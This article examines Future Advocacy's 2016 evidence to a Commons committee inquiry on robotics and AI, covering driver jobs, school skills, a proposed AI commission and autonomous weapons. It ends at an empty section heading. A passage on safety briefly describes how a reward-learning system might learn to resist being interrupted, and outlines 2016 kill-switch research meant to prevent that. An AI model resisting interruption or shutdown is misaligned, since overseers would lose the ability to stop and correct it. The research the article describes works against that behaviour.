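# Olly Buston and Future Advocacy's 2016 evidence to the Commons Science and Technology Committee

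## Who was Future Advocacy, and what had the Committee asked?

Future Advocacy is a British policy and campaigning organisation that Olly Buston founded and has led as chief executive. In 2016 it sent written evidence to an inquiry into robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs. People and organisations submit written evidence in answer to a committee's published questions, and the committee usually publishes it. The Committee's report on the inquiry, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, came out on 12 October 2016. It cites Future Advocacy four times, on professional drivers, education, a "Warnock-style" commission (an expert inquiry into the ethics of a new technology) and autonomous weapons. Everything here about the content of the submission comes from the Committee's quotations and footnotes, not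 from the full text.

### Olly Buston and Future Advocacy

Buston had spent his career in campaigning and party politics. *Olly Buston*, his author page on the site of Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, describes him as a key architect of Make Poverty History, the 2005 British campaign for debt relief, more aid and fairer trade. For seven years he was Europe director of ONE, the anti-poverty campaign co-founded by the singer Bono. He was also a director of Walk Free, a movement against modern slavery, and a senior advocacy officer in Washington for the development charity Oxfam International.

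A second biography, *Olly Buston*, on the website of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, adds that he led the global education campaign at Oxfam and had been an executive director of the Labour Party. The biographies give no dates for the posts and read as if Buston or his staff supplied the text, so "key architect" is probably his own description of his part in Make Poverty History. The posts recur across the biographies with only small differences in job title.

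Both biographies call Future Advocacy a "think tank and consultancy". It published policy research under its own name and also worked for clients. Its stated field was the great challenges of the 21st century, and AI was one of several subjects it covered. A later biography from the National Farmers' Union, *Olly Buston, Chief Executive, Future Advocacy*, describes it as an advocacy, campaigning and communications agency. By then Buston was also running policy and government relations for the chef Jamie Oliver, including campaigns on food standards and junk food advertising.

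It is unclear who funded Future Advocacy in 2016. An undated profile on the job board PolitJobs names the Pathways for Prosperity Commission as a research client, along with the Open Data Institute, the Wellcome Trust, the NHS and the World Wide Web Foundation. The Pathways commission started work in 2018, so the list describes a later period. It does not show whether any client paid for, or had an interest in, the evidence to the Commons.

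### Why the Committee opened the inquiry

The House of Commons appoints the Science and Technology Committee, a select committee, to examine the spending, administration and policy of the Government Office for Science. The Committee had ten members when it published its report: five Conservative, four Labour and one from the Scottish National Party. A select committee can collect evidence, question witnesses and make recommendations. The Government replies in a formal response and can reject the recommendations.

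As part of its "evidence check" work, the Committee had asked the Government for a short statement of the evidence behind its policy on AI. The Government was unable to produce one, so the MPs decided to examine the subject themselves. The UK Parliament's record, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, gives 22 March 2016 as the inquiry's opening date.

Robotics had a longer policy history. According to *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's web page for the inquiry, the Government named robotics and autonomous systems one of its "Eight Great Technologies" in 2012 (the Committee's report gives 2013). In 2014 the public funding agency Innovate UK published a national strategy written by a special interest group, and in March 2015 the Government agreed to set up a Leadership Council to oversee it. When the MPs finished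 their report in autumn 2016, there was still no sign of the council.

The Government's evidence to the inquiry added little. Officials wrote that discussion of AI's social effects involved experts in law and computer science, the national academies, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science) and the Information Commissioner's Office. The Committee remarked that the Government itself was not on the list. When asked to clarify, the Government accepted that it had a part in managing and mitigating any risks, and said it would keep working with outside bodies to inform its decisions on ethics and governance.

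The MPs also explained their timing. Policymakers tend to examine a new technology too late to have much influence on it, but nobody can predict early on how it will develop. The Committee hoped its timing was "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant". Events during the inquiry supported that choice. The 2016 Queen's Speech announced a Modern Transport Bill, meant in part to put the UK at the forefront of driverless vehicles, and the White House ran a series of workshops on AI and began its own review.

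### The four questions

The Committee invited written submissions on four points, which in shortened form were:

- the implications of robotics and AI for the UK workforce and job market, and the Government's preparation for the change in skills and training that might follow;
- how far the UK was exploiting the social and economic opportunities of autonomous systems and AI;
- whether funding, research and innovation in the UK were keeping it at the forefront of these technologies, and what more the Government should do;
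- the social, legal and ethical issues that the technologies raise, and how to address them.

The remit was wide, and respondents did not have to address every point. The Committee cites Future Advocacy on four subjects. Drivers and education fall under the point on jobs and skills, and the commission and autonomous weapons fall under the point on social, legal and ethical issues. It is unclear from the citations whether Future Advocacy also addressed economic opportunities or research funding.

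### What AI looked like in 2016

A week before the inquiry opened, AlphaGo, a program by the London company Google DeepMind, completed a 4–1 win over the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Go has a larger board than chess and usually more moves to choose from at each turn, and researchers had widely regarded it as an unsolved grand challenge for AI. The Committee called the result a watershed moment, and its members visited DeepMind's offices during the inquiry.

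They also cited DeepMind's written evidence that AlphaGo could, at the time, only play Go. The MPs used "narrow" AI to mean software like this, which specialises in a single task. Their working definition came from Transpolitica, another body that had sent evidence. It described AI as a set of statistical tools and algorithms that together form such software and let computers simulate human behaviour such as learning, reasoning and classification.

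Most of the recent progress had come from machine learning, in which an algorithm processes large amounts of training data to find a statistical rule that links inputs to the correct outputs. The programmer does not write out the rules for the task. A spam filter, for example, can learn from many messages which features are associated with junk mail. Voice recognition on phones worked in a similar way. Translation software had improved too, but the Committee noted that it struggled with syntax and did not understand the meaning of what it translated. General AI, meaning a system with abilities similar to human intelligence, did not exist, and experts disagreed about when anyone would build it or whether it was possible.

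Robotics was a separate subject from AI, and most robots in 2016 ran without it. The MPs considered the two together because they expected robots to become the hardware on which learning algorithms would carry out physical and mental tasks. Tania Mathias, the Committee's interim chair, kept expectations low in the press release for the report, contrasting the robots of *Star Wars* with the narrow and specific roles of existing machines. WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) reproduces the release.

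Buston made a bolder forecast in an article for Board Agenda in December 2016, some months after the inquiry had taken its evidence. He too chose DeepMind's game-playing systems as the best-known examples of machine learning. He pointed out that AI already traded shares, filtered email and navigated driverless cars, though most people did not yet feel much effect from it. But he thought its development might have a deeper impact than the industrial revolution, over a shorter time. The MPs also wrote that AI might fundamentally change how people live and work, but added that they could not foresee exactly how.

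### Who gave evidence

The Committee reported receiving 67 written submissions and hearing 12 witnesses in person. Both hearings took place while the Conservative MP Nicola Blackwood was chair. She left the post in July.

The first was on 24 May 2016. The official transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), runs to 82 questions. The witnesses were:

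- Rob Buckingham, director of RACE, the UK Atomic Energy Authority's robotics centre;
- the computer scientists Stephen Muggleton, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Nick Jennings, for a Royal Society working group on machine learning;
- Philip Nelson, chair of Research Councils UK, which represented the public funders of research;
- Richard Moyes of Article 36, a non-governmental organisation concerned about autonomous weapons;
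- Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

On 28 June the MPs asked another 77 questions (*Oral evidence*, 2016). They heard from Rose Luckin, who studied learning with digital technologies at University College London, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford already well known for his estimates of how many jobs machines could take over. The other four witnesses came from Innovate UK, Microsoft, the accountancy and consulting firm Deloitte, and the robot maker ABB.

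All 12 witnesses appeared in those two sessions, and none was from Future Advocacy. Eleven of them had sent written evidence themselves or came from organisations that had, but most of the 67 written submissions were not followed by oral evidence. The MPs therefore never questioned Future Advocacy about its claims. They questioned Osborne, Luckin, Moyes and others about jobs, schools and weapons. Buston did give oral evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI on 14 November 2017, as the UK Parliament transcript shows.

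### The submission as a document

Parliament gave Future Advocacy's evidence the reference ROB0047. The letters stand for the inquiry, and the number identifies the document. The number does not reliably indicate how many submissions came before it, since the references run to at least ROB0076 and the Committee's total was 67.

The Committee's footnotes cite paragraphs 2.5, 3.1, 3.2 and 4.1 of the submission, which therefore had at least three numbered parts, and presumably a first part that the MPs did not cite. The second part had at least five paragraphs. The Committee's passage on drivers cites paragraph 3.1 and its passage on education cites 3.2, so the two subjects were next to each other in the submission, as they are in the Committee's first question. The footnotes do not give the submission's headings, its total length or the name of any signatory.

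The date of Future Advocacy's submission is also uncertain, but it was probably spring 2016. The inquiry opened in late March, and a submission with a nearby reference, ROB0041, is dated April 2016. That submission, from RACE at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, is an example of what a specialist body sent the Committee. RACE began with a key message, introduced itself and its definitions, and then used the Committee's four questions as headings for short numbered or bulleted points. It made three proposals, two about test sites and support for robotics and one for a high-level forum on social, legal and ethical issues. Future Advocacy may have arranged its text differently.

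The Committee credits the evidence to Future Advocacy as an organisation. Buston was its chief executive and probably contributed to the submission, but the citations do not name him, so it is safest to attribute the arguments to Future Advocacy.

Olly Buston's name is on Future Advocacy's own report, *An Intelligent Future?*, published later in 2016, which set out what governments could do to maximise the opportunities of AI and minimise its risks. A listing of the report by Stop Killer Robots, the campaign against autonomous weapons, mentions a section on military uses and a UK survey in which 50 percent of respondents supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report is separate from the evidence to the Commons, so positions Future Advocacy took in it may not have been in the submission.

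## What did the submission say about jobs and education, and did the Committee agree?

The Committee quoted Future Advocacy's points that driverless cars could put professional drivers out of a job and that schools should teach the skills machines would take longest to acquire. The MPs included these points in their chapter on economic and social effects, but did not turn either into a recommendation. They declined to predict whether total employment would fall, and emphasised digital skills most.

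### Professional drivers

In paragraph 3.1 of its evidence, Future Advocacy wrote that autonomous cars could "bring redundancy to an entire industry of professional drivers". The quotation gives no date or number of jobs. The word "could" makes it a warning rather than a forecast, though the possible loss is very large. "Autonomous cars" is the Committee's paraphrase, so it is unclear whether Future Advocacy meant lorries and buses as well as taxis.

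The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee used the quotation in paragraph 19 of its report, as an example in a debate over which sectors were most exposed to automation. It contrasted this example with creative work. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, the Oxford researchers whose estimates dominated the debate, had found that musicians, architects and artists were much more resistant to automation. The Committee did not say whether Future Advocacy was right about drivers.

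The Committee had heard a fuller version of the argument from Osborne. At the hearing on 28 June 2016, the Conservative MP Chris Green asked whether any industry was close to a tipping point. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee transcript, Osborne immediately named autonomous vehicles, which he saw on the streets of Oxford every day. He accepted that even in 10 to 15 years they might not do everything a black cab driver does, such as talking to passengers or loading bags. But an employer can get rid of a job without automating every task in it. Word-processing software replaced the typing pool even though it couldn't do everything typists did, such as making coffee or chatting.

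Osborne was more confident about forklifts, farm and mining vehicles and inter-city trucks than about taxis. His reasoning therefore supports the idea of heavy job losses in some kinds of driving, starting with jobs that mostly involve moving a vehicle, more than the idea that the entire industry would disappear. The Committee left this exchange out of its passage on exposed sectors and relied on Future Advocacy's sentence.

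### The employment figures

Frey and Osborne estimated that 35% of UK jobs were at high risk of automation in the next 10 to 20 years. The Bank of England suggested that up to 15 million could be at risk over the same period. About 31 million people were in work in the UK at the time, so 35% was roughly 11 million jobs, while 15 million was nearly half of the total. The Committee described the Bank's research as similar to Frey and Osborne's and did not explain the difference between the two figures.

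Deloitte had worked with Frey and Osborne on the UK estimate. Its written evidence listed the sectors with the most jobs at high risk, and the Committee reproduced the figures:

| Sector | Jobs at high risk | Share of the sector's workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale and retail | 2,168,000 | 59% |
| Transport and storage | 1,524,000 | 74% |
| Human health and social work | 1,351,000 | 28% |

The transport figure is the closest the Committee's report comes to statistical support for Future Advocacy's claim. However, it covers the whole transport and storage sector, which includes a lot of warehouse work, rather than a single occupation. In *We are one step closer to driverless vehicles*, Woolfe (2017) reported that 600,000 people were licensed to drive heavy goods vehicles in 2015, though not all of them drove for a living, and that there were 297,000 taxi and private hire drivers. Even with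 bus and van drivers added, Deloitte's 1.5 million probably included many people who did other work.

Angus Knowles-Cutler, a vice chairman of Deloitte, cautioned the MPs that the 35% estimate was made "purely from a technology point of view". It took no account of social and political resistance, the difficulty of putting a system into use, or whether a machine would cost less than a worker, all of which he called brakes. Employers had less reason to invest in machines while labour was plentiful and cheap, but a shortage of workers or a rise in wages could speed up automation.

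The estimate therefore measured how many existing jobs machines might be technically able to do. It did not forecast unemployment or subtract the new jobs that technology might create. The same is true of the sector figures, which Knowles-Cutler also described as purely technological. The number of driving jobs that machines could technically do might be much higher than the number actually lost. A vehicle that can drive itself safely still needs legal permission to operate without a driver, and an operator has to find it cheaper than paying one.

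Knowles-Cutler was fairly optimistic about the total number of jobs. Deloitte had studied 360 types of job over the previous 15 years and concluded that technology had destroyed about 800,000 UK jobs, including half of all secretarial, travel agent, counter clerk and librarian jobs. It also concluded that technology had directly or indirectly created 3.5 million jobs, which paid £10,000 a year more on average. Many of the new jobs were technical or professional, but others were creative or caring, which fits Future Advocacy's advice about what schools should teach.

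Osborne did not think this account over-optimistic, but he worried about pay. He gave the example of a truck driver who lost a job to an autonomous vehicle and could find only service work at a much lower wage. The Committee quoted his general concern about inequality but left out the truck driver example, which would have linked it directly to Future Advocacy's point. The MPs also cited Deloitte's finding that jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times more vulnerable than those paying £100,000 or more. In the same paragraph they quoted Deloitte's warning of a "hollowing out" of middle-income jobs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the lowest-paid were most at risk.

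The Committee took no side on total job losses. It reported that some witnesses expected unemployment to rise, while others expected new jobs to replace those lost. It also found no agreement on how fast the change would happen. Tony Prescott, a professor at the University of Sheffield, expected the effects to take several decades, which would give people time to adapt, while the consultancy McKinsey described a change ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution. The Committee's conclusions mention the "potential loss of well-established occupations", but do not name drivers among them.

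### What schools should teach

Future Advocacy advised that the education system should "focus on things that machines will be less good at for longer". The examples the Committee quoted from paragraph 3.2 were creativity, ideation (coming up with ideas), judgement and inter-personal skills. This is an argument from comparative advantage. If machines take over some kinds of work sooner than others, pupils should spend their time on the kinds that will last.

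In paragraph 31 the Committee cited this alongside evidence from Professor Rose Luckin of University College London and Dave Coplin of Microsoft. Luckin complained that schools concentrated on routine cognitive skills, which are the easiest to automate. The transcript shows that she still wanted pupils to understand the basic subjects, but also to learn negotiation, communication and how to combine information from several sources. Coplin thought that science and technology subjects were important but that innovation was dead without art and creativity.

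All three wanted schools to look beyond technical knowledge, but their proposals differed somewhat. Coplin wanted young people to combine empathy and creativity with an ability to use technology. Luckin thought pupils should learn about AI and teachers should use it. She recommended intelligent tutoring systems, which simulate one-to-one teaching by choosing activities to suit each learner and giving feedback. Future Advocacy's test for what to teach, at least as quoted, depends on what machines do badly. If schools applied it strictly, they would spend less time on a skill once software became good at it, whereas Coplin and Luckin would want pupils to learn to do that work with the software.

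Some of the evidence supported the view that creative work would be difficult to automate. Nesta, the innovation foundation, told the Committee that computers do best when a problem is well specified, performance is easy to measure and the setting is simple. They struggle when a task depends on interpretation and nobody has fully specified the final product in advance, which is much more true of composing than of bookkeeping.

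The Committee then warned that creativity might not provide long-term protection, and cited Osborne. But in the hearing Osborne was answering Green's question about what was new in recent automation, not discussing creativity. He said algorithms were starting to substitute for cognitive work as well as manual work, and gave paralegals, junior lawyers, accountants and auditors as examples. His remark is better evidence against relying on judgement, another skill on Future Advocacy's list, because professional judgement is a large part of what lawyers and auditors sell.

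Another of Osborne's answers, which the Committee did not quote, was more damaging to the education argument. He told the MPs that inter-personal and social skills were the most difficult to automate, but were also "somewhat a commodity" and so not very well paid. A school could follow Future Advocacy's advice and still produce a care worker whose job is safe from machines but poorly paid, because pay also depends on how many other people can do the work.

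### The recommendations and the Government's reply

In paragraph 36 the MPs asked the Government to commit to education and training systems that were "geared up for lifelong learning" and flexible enough to adapt as the demands on workers changed. They criticised ministers for a lack of leadership. In paragraph 37 they formally recommended that the Government publish a Digital Strategy without delay to deal with the digital skills crisis. The strategy had been due in January 2016.

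Future Advocacy could have supported all of this, but its evidence had stressed other things. Creativity, judgement and inter-personal skills do not appear in either paragraph. The emphasis on digital skills came from other submissions, including those of Google DeepMind and the trade association techUK, which reported shortages in software development, engineering and data science. It also came from the Committee's own earlier work, since the MPs had already called for action on digital skills in three reports.

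They had reason to doubt that the Government was listening. In 2014 the UK Commission for Employment and Skills, a public body, had published a study of the future of work, with several scenarios for a more automated economy. The Government's evidence did not mention the study, and in July 2016, during the inquiry, ministers announced that they would close the commission.

The Government formally responded on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament record. The Digital Strategy was still unpublished a year after its due date, and appeared in March 2017 (House of Lords Library, 2017). May (2017), in *UK Government to announce boost for artificial intelligence in digital strategy*, reported that it would include a major review of AI's implications for the economy and £17 million for universities to develop AI and robotics. The Committee had asked for the strategy, but the Government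 had promised it before the inquiry began, so the recommendation can have affected its timing at most.

In a separate letter on robotics and AI, the UK Government set out technical priorities for education, which were to get more young people to take science and mathematics subjects, reform the computing curriculum, and improve the teaching of software engineering and data science. These were close to the Committee's emphasis and fairly different from Future Advocacy's. There was a good case for this technical focus. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, later reported growing demand for AI and data skills across the UK workforce, and cited research by the consultancy PwC which found that AI specialist jobs had grown faster than all others since 2016.

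Future Advocacy's view eventually reached mainstream politics. *Starmer's right*, an article in The Lead, describes a speech in which Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, called for schools to put more emphasis on creativity, resilience and emotional intelligence, partly because of AI. There is no evidence that Starmer got the idea from the submission, and many other people had made the same argument by then.

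### How the claims have held up

Ten years on, professional driving in the UK has not become redundant as an industry. Parliament created a legal framework for self-driving vehicles in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, and ministers later chose spring 2026 for the first pilots of commercial services. Osborne's "imminently" was too early for most lorry drivers, while Future Advocacy's statement is harder to call wrong because it gave no deadline.

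The debate over whether automation will create more jobs than it removes has changed little since 2016. An Auto Express column, *Self-driving cars will cost many talented people their jobs*, cites an estimate from the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the industry's trade body, that automated vehicles and related technology could create 342,000 extra jobs, only 12,250 of them in vehicle manufacturing. The columnist asked whether a larger number of drivers would lose their work. Future Advocacy raised the same question in its 2016 evidence. MPs returned to the wider subject in 2026 with an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce, and the UK Parliament schedule for 16 June lists witnesses from NatWest and Siemens.

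The education claim is harder to test. Nesta's *Creativity and the future of skills*, a summary of research with the Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre, forecast that creativity would probably become even more important in the job market. That fits Future Advocacy's advice, but it predicts what employers will want and does not measure how well machines can do creative work.

People may prefer a human for work that needs inter-personal skills, even where a machine is competent. A witness at a later Commons hearing was happy to use a self-service checkout but did not want to go out to dinner in "a giant vending machine". The same witness regretted the lack of data on where people prefer a human.

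Future Advocacy claimed only that humans would keep their advantage in creativity, judgement and dealing with people "for longer" than in other things, not permanently. The title of a 2019 UK Government blog post, *Human skills will always be needed in a technological age*, makes a much bolder claim. But even Future Advocacy's claim was open to doubt in 2016. Osborne told the MPs that algorithms were already doing some of the work of junior lawyers and auditors, while autonomous vehicles were still in development.

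The hedge also makes the advice less useful to a school. A child who was five in 2016 will turn 18 in 2029 and may work into the 2070s. Knowles-Cutler had told the MPs to think 10 to 15 years ahead because people took that long to come through school, university or retraining. For the advice to work, "longer" has to mean at least that long, but the quoted words don't specify a number of years.

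## What did it say about governing AI and autonomous weapons, and how far did the Committee go?

Future Advocacy supported a "Warnock-style" commission on AI. The Committee instead recommended a permanent commission, which the Government did not set up. On autonomous weapons, the Committee used Future Advocacy's evidence to explain what such weapons could do and described a disagreement over human control, but made no recommendation.

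### The Warnock precedent

In 1978, doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). No British law dealt specifically with the technique or with research on the embryos it produced. In 1982 ministers asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a policy. In its 1984 report, the committee accepted IVF, proposed allowing research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and called for a statutory authority to license clinics and laboratories. Parliament put the main proposals into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, and the new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, began licensing in 1991.

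A Warnock-style commission on AI would be a temporary inquiry whose advice ministers might turn into law. Warnock's committee had no regulatory power, but it had influence because ministers had asked for its advice and Parliament eventually legislated.

In the main text of its report, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee credits the idea to a joint submission from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. The four bodies suggested that a commission would make the best use of British expertise. According to a footnote, Future Advocacy made the same point in paragraph 2.5. The footnote does not show whether Future Advocacy gave the same reason or used Warnock's name.

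The claim about British expertise came from people with an interest in it. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute told the MPs that the UK was "world-leading" in research on these questions, and the Committee gave his institute and the Cambridge centre as examples. Both would have been obvious sources of members or advice for a commission.

IVF was also an easier subject for an inquiry. A limited number of clinics and laboratories carried it out, so a regulator could license them, and the 14-day limit gave researchers a clear rule. AI was already in phones, cars and hospitals, and the Committee expected the same ethical and legal problems to recur across fields. AI also had no obvious equivalent of the 14-day limit. Nine years passed between Warnock's appointment and the start of licensing, which would be a long time in a field changing as quickly as AI.

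### Long-term risk and the case for a permanent body

It is unclear whether Future Advocacy's evidence discussed the long-term risks of AI, such as people losing control of a very capable system. Two of the four organisations behind the joint submission were named after such risks or founded to address them, but an organisation worried only about jobs or privacy could also have supported an ethics commission.

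The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, did write about long-term risk, in a personal capacity. His paper, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good had tried to estimate the economic value of an ultra-intelligent machine. He started from a value of £100 billion for the economist John Maynard Keynes and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the enormous effect could be good or bad.

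Price thought this was still true fifty years later, except that the commercial incentives had become much clearer. Each step towards more capable AI would be valuable, so companies and governments would keep developing it. He cited a survey in which most AI researchers thought that a machine with general human abilities was more likely than not within the century. Nobody could give a reliable date, since progress might depend on an unknown number of new ideas.

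He concluded that a single decisive intervention was impractical, and that the UK should instead create a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser to monitor the field and keep researchers, companies and policymakers working together. Price wanted its remit to be explicitly long-term, because otherwise short-term problems would always take priority.

This is a good argument against copying Warnock too closely. An inquiry that reported in 2018 would have known little about the systems of 2026. But a permanent body can be easier for ministers to ignore, since it has no final report that they are expected to answer.

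### What the Committee wrote about safety

The MPs raised the long-term concern in their introduction, quoting an article in which Stephen Hawking and others warned that treating highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". But the passage on safety, in paragraphs 39 to 42, is mostly about the more immediate problem of how to check that an AI system works as intended.

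A system that keeps learning can change after it has been tested, whereas engineers normally expect software to behave the same way after release as it did in testing. Innovate UK told the Committee that "no clear paths exist" for checking autonomous systems whose behaviour changes over time, and David Lane of Heriot-Watt University wrote that traditional methods could not cover such systems. Stephen Muggleton wanted a method for finding exactly where a learning system had failed, so engineers could retrain it.

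The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the UK Computing Research Committee said in evidence that it was critical to be able to prove and measure the reliability, safety and ethical compliance of these systems before anyone deployed them. If Innovate UK was right about the state of the methods, many learning systems could not have met that standard in 2016. The Committee quoted both views without saying what should happen to such systems in the meantime.

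Michael Osborne attributed the gap to researchers concentrating on slightly better performance at well-defined tasks, such as classifying images, and treating the interpretation of their algorithms as a secondary goal. He added that progress was now being made. The Committee illustrated the difficulty with AlphaGo, which won one game against Lee Sedol with a move that nobody could fully explain and that was so unusual commentators assumed a malfunction. This did not matter in a board game, but the MPs pointed out that a patient might want a doctor to justify a treatment that an algorithm had recommended.

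Two pieces of research from June 2016 dealt more directly with controlling AI. Google DeepMind and academics at Oxford were working on what the press called a "kill switch". A system that learns from rewards may learn to prevent people from interrupting it if interruptions reduce its reward. The researchers wanted people to be able to stop a system repeatedly without it learning to resist. Researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which examined how to engineer systems that operate safely. The Committee mentioned both as signs of progress, but did not recommend public funding for such work or a legal duty to test AI systems.

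### Whether to regulate early

Several witnesses thought rules would help the industry. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory argued that people trust airlines partly because they know regulation is strict and investigators examine accidents thoroughly. Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK thought AI would probably need something like the Civil Aviation Authority. Mike Wilson of the robot maker ABB complained that standards were not keeping up with the technology. Innovate UK reported a "genuine request" from researchers and companies for legal and ethical governance, so they could plan around it.

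Some witnesses objected that early rules might stifle innovation. Rob Buckingham of RACE told the MPs not to put "too much red tape" around driverless cars at the wrong time. He wanted companies to test openly in the UK first, so that regulators would know what the problems were. The trade association techUK warned that the UK could lose its lead if it over-regulated. But techUK also called governance frameworks "vital" for discussing the legal and ethical questions, so it could accept a body that discussed principles while objecting to binding rules at that stage.

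The Law Society pointed out that waiting for judges to develop the common law can be expensive and stressful for the people affected, because judges do this only after something has gone wrong. The Government tried to address this for driverless cars by proposing that compulsory motor insurance cover a driver who had handed full control to the vehicle. The courts would then use existing law to decide who was responsible. This would help an injured person get compensation, but it would not settle in advance how safe the car had to be.

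In paragraph 71 the Committee accepted much of the objection. It judged that it was too soon for sector-wide regulation, but said "careful scrutiny" of the ethical, legal and social questions should begin immediately. Nick Jennings had given a reason for starting early when he contrasted AI with genetically modified crops, on which he thought scientists had engaged the public too late.

Industry could easily accept the compromise. On the day the Committee published its report, techUK's *UK must take leadership in AI development and implementation* (2016) welcomed the findings as a step in the right direction.

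### The commission the Committee wanted

In paragraph 73, the Committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute. The commission would examine the social, ethical and legal implications of AI, establish principles for developing and using it, and advise the Government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". The Committee did not explain that phrase. Read literally, it would let the commission consider limits on the development of AI itself, which goes further than anything else in the Committee's conclusions on governance.

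The main difference was that Warnock's committee produced one report and disbanded, while the AI commission would keep watching the field and could change its advice. The commission's task was also less definite, since Warnock had to recommend a policy on a particular set of medical and scientific practices, but the commission would cover everything from biased training data to privacy and run a programme of public dialogue. Neither body had the power to make or enforce rules. But ministers had appointed Warnock to advise them, while the AI commission would sit in a research institute, and the Committee did not ask the Government to promise a reply to the commission's advice.

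Nesta had proposed a different permanent body, a Machine Intelligence Commission with powers similar to those of the defunct Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. Nesta's chief executive, Geoff Mulgan, complained that "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done". The body the Committee proposed would have taken on that job. Its duration would have been closer to what Price and Nesta wanted than to Warnock's, but the Committee did not adopt Price's explicit focus on the long term.

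The MPs asked for the commission to include lawyers, philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists and engineers, along with people from industry, non-governmental organisations and the public. They also wanted it to work closely with a Council of Data Ethics, which they had recommended in an earlier inquiry. The Government had agreed to set up that council, also at the Turing Institute, so the Committee had some reason to expect a favourable answer this time.

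### What the Government did

Alan Wilson, the Turing Institute's chief executive, wrote to the Committee on 21 October 2016, nine days after publication, and offered to lead the creation of the commission if the recommendation went ahead. Stephen Metcalfe, the Committee's new chair, welcomed the offer. Tech Monitor called the letter "a big step forward" and reported that the institute had agreed to work with the Government. That report was premature, because Wilson was writing to a committee of MPs and his offer was conditional.

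It did not go ahead. In January 2017, the Government responded that the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academies for science and for the humanities and social sciences, were already doing similar work. Their review had begun before the Government replied. On the day the Committee published its findings, the Royal Society (2016) described a "rapid review" of data science and technologies such as machine learning, which would recommend how to govern them.

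In a statement from the Royal Society (2017), Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who chaired the academies' project, welcomed the "signal" in the response that the Government would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation. They did not mention a standing commission.

The academies published their findings in June 2017. A later membership of the Science and Technology Committee criticised them in a 2018 report on algorithms, writing that the academies had covered important principles of data protection but had not tackled algorithms more generally. The Government had in effect answered a request for a permanent commission with a temporary review. Warnock's inquiry was also temporary, but ministers used the academies' review as a reason not to create a new body, and it led to no law on AI.

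Other bodies later took on parts of the role. In November 2017 the Government announced an industry-led AI Council, an Office for AI, and a £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise on governance. The centre was the closest to what the Committee had asked for. The Government promised to give it a statutory basis but never did, and in 2024 it became a unit inside a government department. The AI Safety Institute, which the Government founded in 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, tests advanced models and works on some of the safety problems the Committee discussed.

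Legislation has been slower. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), ministers agreed in January 2025 that the UK needed AI-specific law and said they would shortly consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. In March 2026, a member of the Lords asked about plans to regulate AI in robotics and machinery. The minister began the answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by citing £52 million for hubs to help businesses adopt robots.

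### Autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Future Advocacy wrote in paragraph 4.1 of its evidence that they could have "the power to kill without any human intervention" in identifying and attacking a target. The Committee quoted this straight after its own definition of LAWS, so the quotation serves mainly as an explanation. Readers cannot tell from the quotation whether Future Advocacy thought such weapons were wrong, or what it wanted the Government to do.

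The MPs treated autonomous weapons as a future problem. Innovate UK told them that completely autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but the trend towards more autonomy in military systems was clear. In its evidence, Google DeepMind also raised the possible use of AI in such weapons and the implications for global stability.

Most of the argument about autonomous weapons came from Richard Moyes of Article 36, the only witness from a group that campaigned on weapons. He thought a human should specify the target against which a weapon uses force, and that it would not be enough for an officer to switch on a system and leave it to find something to attack. He also said military personnel might not want to take responsibility for a system if they could not quite understand how it worked or be sure what it would do. This lack of transparency was harmless in AlphaGo but would be very serious in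 a weapon.

The Government thought existing law was enough. At a UN meeting in November 2015, it was "not convinced of the value of creating additional guidelines or legislation", and considered international humanitarian law the right basis for assessing any weapon. That law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever weapon they use. The Government had also said that British weapons would always be under human control.

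Article 36 found that assurance incomplete because officials had not explained what form of control they meant, or how much. A person can control a weapon by approving each target, or only by choosing the area and time in which it operates. Some naval guns can already fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. A strict rule might prohibit those guns, while a loose one might permit most of the weapons that worried Moyes. Both sides said they wanted human control, so they disagreed largely about what it meant.

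In *Ensuring meaningful human control*, a summary of its evidence, Article 36 accused the UK of trying to avoid international agreement on this question. It asked for a broad review so that defence interests alone would not settle policy and the UK's position on weapons would fit its wider view of AI in society.

The Committee did not take up the request. It reported both positions in three paragraphs and then moved on to governance in general. Neither its recommendations nor its list of issues for the standing commission mentions weapons, although the list includes "increasing accountability" and weapons were one of the Committee's two main examples of accountability problems. The commission might have chosen to examine them. The MPs did not give a reason, but they may have preferred to leave military policy to the Defence Committee, which had already questioned the Ministry of Defence about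 the law on weapons.

### Support for a ban

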